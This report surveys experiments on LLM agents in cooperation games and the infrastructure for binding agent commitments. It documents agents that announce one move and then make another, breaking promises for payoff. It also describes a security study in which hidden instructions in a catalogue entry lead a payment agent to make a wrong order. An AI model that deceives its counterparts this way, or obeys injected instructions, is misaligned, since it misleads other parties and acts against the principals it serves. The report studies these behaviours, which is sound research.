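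The GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their promises equally often. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and got a payoff of 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and got a higher average payoff of 2.99.

Repetition often made agents more honest. In the bill-splitting game, Claude agents playing copies of themselves broke all their promises in the first round and 6% in the second, then settled at between 12% and 28%. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly 100% of their promises at first and fewer than 10% later. But GPT-5.2 continued to break 90% to 100% of its promises in the bill-splitting game, and its rate of broken promises in the volunteering game rose from 10% to about a third.

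Agents that became more honest didn't necessarily cooperate. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents split a restaurant bill, both at first said they would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round both were saying they would order the expensive dish, and their ratings of one another had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But they ordered the expensive dish in every round, and neither ever got a payoff above 2.

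Mixed groups also left some agents persistently worse off. A single Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish after the others announced that they would. In a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, its average payoff was 0.82 per round, while theirs was 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, even though the agents could see who had broken their word. The Llama agent did even worse when it spoke last, because it then had more false announcements to act on.

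Shi and colleagues found much smaller gaps in the other games, because an agent that makes a false announcement there gains less at the expense of those who believe it. The hold-up game is closer to bill-splitting, since a seller that believes a false promise to pay 11 loses 8 and the buyer gains the full value of the adaptation.

### Greedy, step-by-step or neither

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol fit step-by-step choice almost perfectly in the one-shot hold-up game. They invest when the later return is protected, so they aren't greedily maximizing their immediate payoff, but they don't invest when the buyer is free to exploit them. Better planning would therefore not raise investment between them.

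Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are harder to classify. They often misjudged what the other side would accept, but they weren't simply greedy, because poor investment choices lost them only 10 to 19 on average, while never investing would have lost them 57.5 in the film studio example. They lost less when the other side's response was stated, which suggests that more reasoning or better information about the other side might help them.

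The open models in the hidden-information games often failed to choose the better move, even when an estimate inside the network pointed to it, so they fit neither description. In repeated games, Kang's simpler Qwen agents also failed to follow a cooperative path that would have benefited them. A commitment device depends on the other side responding to changed incentives, so it may have little effect on agents that respond to them so unreliably.

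The promise studies can't distinguish greedy from step-by-step choice in a single round, because no move follows the private one and both lead to the same action. GPT-5-mini would behave the same way under either. Some models chose in neither way. Llama-4-Maverick ordered cheap dishes even though this lowered its own payoff, and Qwen3-30B kept promises that lowered its payoff in the public goods game. Qwen3-30B also kept most of its promises in the effort game when breaking them would have raised its payoff and hurt nobody, so it may have been repeating its announcement rather than honouring it.

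These studies did not test whether Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol would keep a promise it had made itself. Without having made a promise, the models offered 0 or 1 for an adapted unit. Until someone tests whether they keep their promises, a seller has little reason to spend 8 because either model promised something in return.

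## Which commitments and institutions help in tests with AI agents

In the hold-up experiment, a binding option raised investment from 0% to 100%, but the researchers wrote the contract and tested it in only one game. Four other studies from 2026 gave language models a wider choice of tools. In two of them, the agents also had to work out the terms, which is harder than using a contract someone else designed.

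### Four tools, the same dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game with three players and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower price, with a $2 bonus for the player that named it and a $2 deduction for the other. If the other player names more than $2, undercutting them by $1 earns more than matching them, so careful reasoners end up at $2.

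The trust game is the closest to hold-up. If the first player invests and the second shares the proceeds, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets 0. The second player always does better by keeping everything, so the first doesn't invest and each gets 4.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All were instructed to maximise their own points. Without any tool, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half of its decisions, but in the public goods game it contributed only about a fifth of the time.

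The tools worked as follows:

- With repetition, an agent kept the same partner, saw the last three rounds, and had an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- With reputation, an agent got a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediators, each agent wrote a plan for a mediator and voted for every plan it approved of. Each agent then decided whether to hand its move to the winning mediator.
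- With contracts, the agents proposed payments that would depend on their moves and voted in the same way. The winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it.

A short contract is enough for the trust game. A second player that keeps all the proceeds of an investment must pay the first player 11. The second player then gets 9 by keeping everything and 10 by sharing, so the first player can safely invest.

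The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually replace the others.

| Tool | All six models equally common | After better-paid models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not calculated |
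| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Theory doesn't predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, if future rounds are likely enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the differences must come from how well the agents use each tool.

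Mediators did worse than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their move to the winning mediator, even when doing so was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which move was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In the simulation, such models die out and mediators do as well as contracts. The simulation shows which of these six models would spread if users switched to the highest earners, but not how a model would change if its developer trained it in these games.

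When another model classified the agents' reasoning, the most common justifications were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium, so cooperation under these tools doesn't seem to come from kindness.

### Why reputation did so badly

The weak results for reputation matter more than its place in one table suggests, because a seller that can't expect to meet the same buyer again has to rely on the buyer's reputation. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. If the partner had defected, the agents defected 80% to 100% of the time.

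In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in at least half of its first rounds. A few early defections can undermine cooperation in many later meetings, because a record of defecting may mean that an agent is selfish or that it was punishing a selfish agent.

Information about the partner's earlier partners should help an agent judge its partner, but it reduced cooperation. Showing a longer history also reduced cooperation, as did raising the chance of another round, which should have increased it. These agents were therefore not responding to reputation in the way the theory requires. They did much better with a fixed partner, and in that setting the length of the history and the chance of another round made little difference.

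### How good the agents' proposals were

A group needs only one good contract, since everyone votes on the proposals and the winning one applies to all. At least one proposal usually won the approval of every agent. Cooperation was a best move whatever the others did under 94% of the proposed contracts in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The trust game was harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a working contract 83% of the time, but the other models did so only 50% to 67% of the time. The average across all four games may therefore overstate how well agents would write contracts to prevent hold-up.

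A high total gain can also be split unevenly among the agents. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the gain it would have made if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous in this setting.

Each combination of models had only three runs, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one pairing. The players also choose their moves at the same time, and neither has to spend money before seeing what the other will do.

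### Help now, repayment later

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of paying first. In its board game, CT-Bench, two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Red has 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue has 14 blue and 2 green. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

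A player can promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves in return for the same favour. Nothing enforces the promise, so when the partner tries to enter a square covered by it, the player can refuse to pay, even if the partner has already helped it.

There were 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can finish alone. On another 20, neither can finish without two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help. Each of six models played against a copy of itself with instructions to be selfish. Before the game, the two players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract for up to eight turns:

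- In a code contract, the players agree which squares each will pay for. A judge model, Qwen3-235B, turns this into a structured record, and both players have to confirm it. A program then transfers the chips automatically.
- In a natural-language contract, the players agree on the same kind of terms, but nobody writes them up. The judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move.
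- In a points contract, each player promises the other up to 20 points for reaching the goal, and a program transfers them at the end.

Wyse and colleagues point out that in earlier research on trained agents, including work by Christoffersen and co-authors, the agents could only bargain over a number in a contract of fixed form. In their own study, the agents had to work out the terms by talking.

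The table gives the share of games in which both players reached the goal. In a second version of the game, the players swapped chips immediately and didn't have to rely on promises.

| Contract | Help promised for later | Chips swapped at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 65% |
| Natural language | 57% | 53% |
| Points | 62% | 66% |
| Code | 79% | 71% |

Code contracts added 19 percentage points when players had to rely on promises, but only 6 when they could swap chips at once. We would expect this difference if the contracts work mainly by solving a commitment problem.

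Code contracts helped some models much more than others. They raised the share of games in which both players finished from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 80% for Qwen3-235B and from 26% to 68% for Qwen3-30B. For the other three models, the share changed by 4 percentage points or less. Two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, already finished in more than 80% of games without a contract, and Haiku broke only 1% of its promises. On the boards where each player needed the other, Haiku scored the maximum of 70 points per player without a contract and 65 with one.

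However, how often a model broke its promises doesn't fully explain how much it gained from contracts. Llama 4 Scout broke 53% of its promises but gained nothing from the contracts, while GPT-4.1 broke 23% and gained a lot. Scout and Maverick were unusually willing to make swaps that didn't benefit them, despite being instructed to be selfish. These swaps may have got both players to the goal without a contract.

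Hold-up was clearest when Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-30B on boards where each needed the other. Qwen3-30B kept 6 of its 102 promises when it moved first and none of its 31 promises when it moved second.

| Who moves first | Contract | GPT-4.1's average score | Qwen3-30B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 54 | 47 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 3 | 52 |
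| Qwen3-30B | Code | 49 | 65 |

When Qwen3-30B went first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, then stopped helping once it reached the goal. A code contract prevented this exploitation and also raised Qwen3-30B's own score by 13 points.

### Why the wording of the contract mattered

On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal more often with a code contract (79% of games) than with no contract (61%), but less often with a natural-language contract (46%).

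The judge doesn't seem to be the reason. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved, although their check didn't count moves the judge wrongly refused. The contracts weren't much less generous either. Under both kinds, players covered about 1.3 squares each, when each needed two.

The players therefore had to make further deals during the game, and they made about half as many under natural-language contracts as under code contracts. When they turned down a deal, they cited their existing contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code contracts. An agent with a long, friendly conversation on record may assume that the conversation settled everything, whereas a gap is easier to see in an explicit list of squares.

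Points contracts failed for a different reason. The agents still had to make individual promises and keep them, even though the contract in principle makes helping profitable without listing any squares. A chip is worth 5 points, so an agent that will receive more than 10 points when its partner arrives should be willing to give up two chips. On boards where one player controlled the last squares before the goal, points contracts reduced that player's rate of broken promises only from 30% to 21%. For two copies of Qwen3-30B, the average score on mutually dependent boards rose from 6 to 9 with a points contract and to 50 with a code contract.

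### When one side doesn't need the other

On the boards where only Blue needed help, code contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Red could have demanded something in return for its help, but in 49% of these contracts, each side agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

The result looks good for total surplus but less good for Red's principal. Without a contract, no model got both players to earn more than each could have alone. Both players did so on only 6% of the boards with code contracts, 9% with natural-language contracts and 10% with points contracts.

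Points contracts made it easier to see what Red's help was worth, and their terms were much harsher. In 39% of these contracts, only one player would receive any points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red opened by asking for all 20 of Blue's points and settled for 18, with nothing in return. Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when the two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips and best routes, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

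Most of these results come from a single run per board. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, the ranking of the contracts stayed the same, but the model's finishing rate with natural-language contracts shifted by about 10 points. The prompts also gave each agent the best route for both players. Agents that had to find the routes themselves could easily have negotiated worse contracts.

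### Keeping a group from running

Agents may also leave a group because they fear that others will. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested this in three simulated markets with seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All the agents in a market ran on the same model.

In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. Each unit deposited pays 1 if the depositor withdraws it, or 1.114 if the depositor waits until the end and the bank survives. The bank has little cash, and its long-term assets are worth 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if sold early. Once the cash runs out, the bank has to sell assets that would have been worth 1.33 at the end to pay out 1, and this payment cancels a debt of only 1.114. Each such withdrawal costs the bank about 0.22, and the bank fails once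 depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of the 15 deposits.

In the debt game, a borrower owes money to eight lenders. Two of them can demand repayment in round 1, and others can do so later. The borrower's assets pay out only from round 4, and if it sells them earlier, it gets 70% of their value. In the crowdfunding game, a project needs pledges from 14 of 15 backers within nine rounds. A backer gets 1.15 if the project launches, but loses 3% interest for every round its money is in the pool.

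In these games, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a depositor that expects the others to stay does better by staying too. The agents therefore need reassurance that the others will stay more than they need different payoffs.

Fu and colleagues compared three ways to provide it:

- With paid commitments, the bank, borrower or founder offers money to agents that promise to stay in. An agent that accepts can't leave early. The payment is due only if the venture succeeds, but it counts as a debt from the start.
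- With central agreements, the same party asks for a promise without paying for it. An agent that signs can leave after giving one round's notice.
- With coalitions, the depositors, lenders or backers organise themselves. Members see how much the others have committed and can vote to tell outsiders the total. Leaving takes longer, and an agent that leaves can't return.

The table counts successes out of 35 runs, five for each model.

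| Outcome | No tool | Paid commitments | Central agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Borrower pays every lender | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Project launches | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Every tool helped on average in every market. Paid commitments launched the most projects but took until round 3.3 on average, compared with round 1.3 for coalitions. Because waiting costs interest, coalitions produced the highest total surplus. With Claude Sonnet 5, projects launched in all five runs with paid commitments and never otherwise, yet total surplus was slightly lower with the payments than with no tool, when nothing launched.

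### Why the best tool varied

Paying depositors is a poor way to reassure them because the bank has little to spare. If everyone stays, its assets will be worth about 18.2 and it will owe 16.7. It can promise at most about 1.5 in extra payments, or 0.1 per depositor, before it fails its own solvency test, and every payment it promises leaves less room for withdrawals. The banks used paid offers sparingly, and fewer depositors committed themselves.

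The difference between the bank and the borrower may come from how many agents have to leave before the venture fails. The bank can survive losing more than half its deposits, so a coalition has time to grow. On the study's numbers, the borrower becomes insolvent immediately if both of the lenders due in round 1 ask for their money. Of the 29 failures without a tool, 26 came before the borrower's first assets paid out. Letting the borrower approach those two lenders directly may therefore work better than relying on a coalition to form by itself. Fu and colleagues say that the best tool depends on the timing and structure of the debts, but they didn't test this explanation.

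The ranking is less certain than the averages suggest, because central agreements and coalitions would have tied if one more or one fewer bank had survived. A rerun of the games with four of the models, under easier and harder financial conditions, gives better evidence. Coalitions again did best in the bank run under both conditions, and central agreements did best in the debt game.

In some cases, results also varied more between models than between tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saved the bank in every run, even without a tool, but in the debt game it succeeded only with coalitions. GPT-5.6 Sol saved the bank in only 2 of 20 runs across all four conditions. With paid commitments, GPT-5.6 Terra saved it in 2 of 5 runs under normal conditions and in 5 of 5 under harder ones. This suggests that five runs are too few to judge a single model.

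How early agents commit seems to matter more than the type of promise they make. Of the runs in which more than 45% of agents committed themselves in the first three rounds, 82% succeeded, compared with 37% of the runs in which no more than 10% did. This doesn't prove that early commitment caused the success, since confident agents may both commit early and stay anyway.

The tools also gave agents fresher information. An agent with a tool could learn about new commitments before it decided, while an agent without one saw only last round's figures. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of binding commitments. A public count of how many agents intended to stay might have produced part of the improvement without binding anyone.

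### Telling a model that a contract exists

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a very different result in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 scenarios about high-stakes decisions, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister chooses between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice.

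Cobben and colleagues found that six models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 62% of cases. They then added a few sentences to the prompt. Telling the models that a respected mediator had recommended the cooperative move raised this rate by 31 percentage points, while telling them that the other side had signed a binding contract to cooperate raised it by only 3.

Neither tool in this study worked as its name suggests, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that contracts slightly outperform mediators. The mediator only recommended moves, which gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The 31 points therefore show that the models tend to follow advice from a source they trust. An agent with this tendency might also follow a message falsely attributed to a mediator, but the study didn't test this.

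The contract wording described an unconditional promise by the other side, which gives a selfish agent a reason to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to go straight in Chicken. Both players got the same message and neither was bound, so crashes in Chicken rose from 6% to 38%. A non-binding message that the other side intended to swerve raised crashes to 26%. The small average gain from contracts is therefore evidence against one-sided, unconditional promises, but it is weak evidence about contracts that bind both sides.

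These agents were also more inclined to cooperate from the start, which left less room for a tool to improve cooperation. They read a story about weapons or patients, and across a wider group of 15 models, both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated in 47% of cases. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium move, which is to defect, about 91% of the time, close to how the newer models in *CoopEval* behaved.

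### Comparing the results

| Study | Setting | Without a tool | Best tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Four one-shot dilemmas | 7% of the possible gain | Contract, 80% | Simultaneous moves, three runs per combination |
| Wyse and colleagues | Board game with promised help | Both finish in 60% of games | Code contract, 79% | Mostly one run per board, and older models |
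| Fu and colleagues | Bank run | Bank survives in 23% of runs | Coalition, 74% | Tools also bring fresher information |
| Fu and colleagues | Debt | Borrower pays in 17% of runs | Central agreement, 63% | Five runs per model |
| Cobben and colleagues | Written scenarios | Highest total in 62% of cases | Mediator's advice, 93% | Tools exist only as text in the prompt |

Across the studies that built working tools, selfish agents often failed without them and did better when they could bind themselves. Agents also usually accepted a tool when offered one. In CT-Bench, for example, players signed a contract in 86% of negotiations. This makes it less likely that agents would ignore such tools in practice, a concern after Christoffersen and colleagues' difficulties with trained agents.

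The findings on payments conflict. Contracts built on payments did best in the one-shot dilemmas, but paid commitments produced less total surplus than either unpaid tool in all three financial games. The most likely reason is that agents need new incentives in the dilemmas and reassurance in the financial games. CT-Bench doesn't clearly support either finding. Its agents had an incentive to break promises, but points contracts did little because they rewarded the final result and didn't protect individual promises.

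There is no agreement on whether more capable models need less help. In the one-shot dilemmas, the weakest models used the tools worst. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model in *CoopEval*, did badly in the bank run even with tools. The results also do not cover every proposed tool. Tewolde and colleagues leave for later work agents that read each other's source code, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had already studied such games in 2025.

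### Enforcement that never fails

In every tool that worked, the researchers' software carried out the terms. It applied the payments in the one-shot dilemmas and moved the chips in CT-Bench, where a player that couldn't deliver a promised chip immediately scored zero. In the bank run, the program overrode any agent that had committed to stay and then tried to withdraw. Agents could choose whether to disclose their commitments, but they couldn't lie about them.

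None of the agents had to pay for enforcement, question the enforcer's honesty or dispute what had happened, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. How far results fall with weaker enforcement depends on what the enforcement fails to cover. Hidden effort removed part of the benefit in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and renegotiation removed all of it in the hold-up game.

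Weaker commitments did surprisingly well in the financial games. The bank survived in 25 of 35 runs when agents signed a central agreement that they could leave with one round's notice, compared with 19 runs under paid commitments that allowed no exit. A depositor has no reason to leave if it believes the others will stay, whereas the buyer in the hold-up game always gains by leaving.

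## What could bind an agent in deployment

Two firms whose agents trade in the real world need something other than researchers' software to carry out their agreements. It has to hold up against people who would profit from getting around it.

Take the aquarium's custom treatment unit, which costs 8 thousand dollars to adapt and is then worth 22 instead of 10. The supplier needs to be sure of a price such as 11 before it starts work. The deal has seven steps, and a different device could help at each one:

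| Step | What a device could bind | What would enforce it | What could still go wrong | State of the device in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms choose their agents | Which models and tools they use | The marketplace that hosts the agents | A firm takes its business elsewhere | Calculations from existing data |
| The agents identify themselves | Each agent's code and owner | Cryptographic checks | The owner switches the agent off | Research prototype |
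| They exchange designs and budgets | What each agent can remember | Sealed computer hardware | Secrets leak out | Hardware exists, its use in bargaining is theory |
| They settle the price | The pricing rule | A program that both sides use | One side enters false limits | Company demo |
| The aquarium authorises payment | What its agent may buy and spend | The supplier and payment companies | Someone deceives the agent before it signs | Published specification, attacked in a test system |
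| The supplier adapts the unit | The aquarium's money | An escrow company or program | Nobody can check the work | Escrow exists, a version for agents is a draft |
| The firms disagree about the result | The firms themselves | A court | The contract doesn't cover the case | Courts exist, rules for agents are unsettled |

Four problems come up repeatedly: a firm can change its agent's model or instructions, courts and programs can't observe every fact, contracts don't cover every case, and the two sides can later replace the terms they agreed on.

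### Choosing the agents

How well a firm's agent does depends on which agent the other side deploys, so firms are already playing a game when they choose their agents, before those agents interact. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator influence this choice.

In one invented example, two firms deploy bargaining agents. Each firm can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. The tool makes deals more efficient but gives the second firm a larger share of the gains.

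| What the firms deploy | First firm gets | Second firm gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models and the tool (the equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool (the equilibrium if the marketplace bans the tool) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Banning the tool raises the total but leaves the second firm 0.05 worse off, so that firm would have a reason to use a different marketplace.

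Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from earlier bargaining experiments on 13 language models. If both sides could choose freely, one would pick Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models would raise their total payoff by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with discounts if both sides follow the advice, would raise it by about 30%. The discounts would cost the marketplace about 10% of the original total payoff.

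These are calculations, since nobody has run a marketplace under either rule. The 11% also depends on leaving out one of the Gemini models. If firms could use that model too, they might end up in an equilibrium worse than having no rule.

A marketplace that runs both agents on its own computers could help the supplier more by freezing the agents' models and instructions until the deal ends. The aquarium then couldn't replace a fair agent with a ruthless one once the supplier has paid for the work. The aquarium's staff could still take over the negotiation, unless the marketplace accepted offers only from the frozen agent.

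If nothing limits which agents principals can deploy, they may compete to deploy the toughest bargainers. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

### Proving which agent is running

If no marketplace hosts both agents, the supplier needs another way to find out whom it is dealing with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes an ID for each running agent, which could link to its owner and to certificates about its behaviour. But the proposal leaves open how to check that a certificate belongs to the agent that is running.

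Certifiers can also be unreliable. TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that relies less on trusting a certifier. The owner confirms its identity biometrically, and the system generates a cryptographic proof that a specific program and configuration produced the agent's actions. If the aquarium secretly swapped the program, the proof should fail.

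Such proofs require a lot of computation for the large neural networks inside today's agents. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that the methods of the time could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower.

Trusted hardware can provide similar assurance with less overhead. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer chip that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. It can show an outsider which code and model it is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which this protection slowed one generation of Nvidia chips by no more than 7%, as well as attacks that extract secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use.

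*Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that even a perfect proof can't stop an owner from switching its agent off. The aquarium could run a certified agent that always pays 11 for an adapted unit, wait until the supplier has done the work, and then replace the agent with one that offers 1. The supplier is safe only if the aquarium would lose something by replacing the agent, for example because its money is already in an account that only the certified agent can use.

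### Agents that can forget

The supplier's agent may want to show the aquarium its design so that the aquarium can judge whether the unit will fit. But the aquarium could then take the design to a cheaper workshop. Economists call this problem Arrow's information paradox, in which a buyer won't pay for information before inspecting it and doesn't need to pay afterwards.

Schlegel and Sun suggest letting agents commit to forgetting. The aquarium's agent would inspect the design inside trusted hardware, which would delete what the agent had learned if the two sides didn't reach a deal. A human engineer who inspected the design could only promise not to use what they had seen.

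Forgetting can also help a seller commit to its prices. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a customer may want the same product today and tomorrow. In dollar terms, suppose its value to the customer is the same on both days and equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100.

A seller with a memory charges $30 today. If the customer buys, the seller learns that they value the product highly and charges $60 tomorrow. Otherwise it charges $30 again. A customer who values the product at $50 therefore doesn't buy today. The seller earns $45 on average over the two days. A seller that commits to forgetting the first day charges $50 on both days and earns $50.

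However, the customer loses more than the seller gains. On these numbers, the customer's average benefit falls from $32.50 to $25, so total surplus falls from $77.50 to $75. Marketplaces therefore shouldn't assume that a commitment to forget benefits everyone just because an agent wants to make it.

Forgetting wouldn't solve the hold-up problem either, because the aquarium wants to offer almost nothing for the unit whether or not it remembers that the supplier adapted it. Schlegel and Sun's analysis is also entirely theoretical, although the hardware exists.

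### Settling the price

Firms that don't trust language models to agree on a price can leave that step to ordinary code. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demo in which agents search for products and talk to each other, but a fixed program called an arbiter sets every binding price.

The buyer's side enters the most it will pay, and a program on the seller's side enters the least it will accept. Neither side sees the other's limit. If the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, the arbiter sets the price halfway between them, first lowering the buyer's limit to the catalogue price if it is higher. The buyer must separately approve the offer before any money moves. For a holiday with a catalogue price of $1,050, a buyer's limit of $1,000 and a seller's limit of $910 lead to a price of $955. If the buyer's limit were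 $900, there would be no deal.

Whether this would help the supplier depends on when the arbiter sets the price. Suppose both sides enter honest limits and the catalogue price is too high to affect the result. If the arbiter acts after the supplier has decided whether to adapt the unit, the supplier's lowest acceptable price is 0 in either case, because any money for the work has already been spent. The price is then 11 for an adapted unit and 5 for a plain one. Adapting the unit costs 8, so the supplier leaves it plain and gets 5 instead of 3.

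If the arbiter acts before the work starts, the lowest price the supplier will accept for an adapted unit is 8. The arbiter sets the price at 15, and each side gains 7. Splitting the difference therefore solves the hold-up problem only if the price is binding before the supplier spends anything.

The parties may not enter their true limits, though. If the aquarium's staff entered a limit of 1 after the supplier had adapted the unit, the price would be 0.5. Cognizant acknowledges that its method doesn't guarantee truthful bids, that the arbiter considers only price, not quality or timing, and that any change in requirements needs a new deal. The company reports no test results, so the demo shows only that someone has built such an arbiter.

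### Authorising the payment

The aquarium also needs to limit what its own agent can spend. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, for this purpose in 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed records called mandates to authorise purchases.

If the aquarium's staff won't be present for the purchase, they approve an open mandate in advance, such as permission to buy one treatment unit for up to 11. It specifies the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use the mandate. Once the agent agrees on an order, the supplier signs the terms and the agent signs a closed mandate for that exact order. Ordinary code then checks the signatures and limits before any money moves, so a payment of 15 would fail.

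These mandates protect the aquarium from its agent but do little to protect the supplier. An agent permitted to spend up to 11 can still offer 1 once the supplier has done the work. A closed mandate authorises a definite amount, but the agent signs it at checkout, and the supplier may have to start work weeks earlier.

Shops and shopping platforms can use AP2 within a wider standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), the business must sign the price and items, and the platform must supply the customer's signed mandates. A later version, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), applies these rules only if both sides support them.

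The best security evidence comes from Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*. They found no complete public AP2 system to examine, so they built one. They identified 48 threats, rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five set-ups, and showed that attackers could exploit all eight.

Attackers can mislead an agent before it signs instead of forging its signature. For example, hidden instructions in a catalogue entry could lead the aquarium's agent to order a unit that doesn't fit, and every signature would still be valid. Aviv and colleagues attacked their own system, so their results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed against a company's defences.

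Good records make it easier to sort out mistakes afterwards. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a Mastercard system that proves after a purchase what the customer authorised, which helps with disputes but doesn't prevent bad purchases. AP2's mandates can also serve as evidence, but the specification doesn't cover how to resolve a dispute or how an agent can pass its authority to another agent.

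*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests going further and reversing a transaction if a neutral party finds that one agent manipulated the other. A bank can return a payment, but the supplier can't undo its work on the unit. Easy reversals could also make firms less careful about supervising their agents.

Companies have good reasons to build these systems themselves, but they may not build them to work together. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the industry standards body FIDO Alliance, warns that firms could create incompatible payment systems for AI agents. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* questions whether private firms have enough reason to make such infrastructure secure, fair to all agents and interoperable.

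### Holding the money

Escrow deals more directly with the supplier's problem. The aquarium pays 11 to a third party, which could be a company or a smart contract, before the work starts. The third party passes the money to the supplier if the supplier delivers an adapted unit, and otherwise returns it to the aquarium.

The difficulty is checking whether the unit is properly adapted. A smart contract can't inspect a filter collar, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says such contracts don't work without a reliable digital link to the physical facts. The firms could pay an inspector, but then both would depend on the inspector's honesty. If the firms were trading a dataset instead, a program could do part of the inspection.

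*VCAP-AP2 Binding* (Stone, 2026) proposes a way to add escrow and delivery checks to AP2. Stone, who works for SwarmSync.AI, submitted it as an individual Internet-Draft, a document used to circulate ideas for technical standards. The draft expired in September 2026 and is not an agreed standard.

Escrow could also help if nobody can inspect the work. An option to buy at 11 needs no inspection, but it fails if the aquarium can let it lapse and then offer 1. Suppose the aquarium also deposits 12, which goes to a charity if the aquarium gets the unit without paying 11. Buying an adapted unit for 1 would then leave the aquarium with 22 − 1 − 12 = 9, while using the option would leave it with 22 − 11 = 11. If the unit is plain, the aquarium does best to walk away and take back its deposit. The supplier therefore adapts the unit, and the escrow program only has to check who ends up with it.

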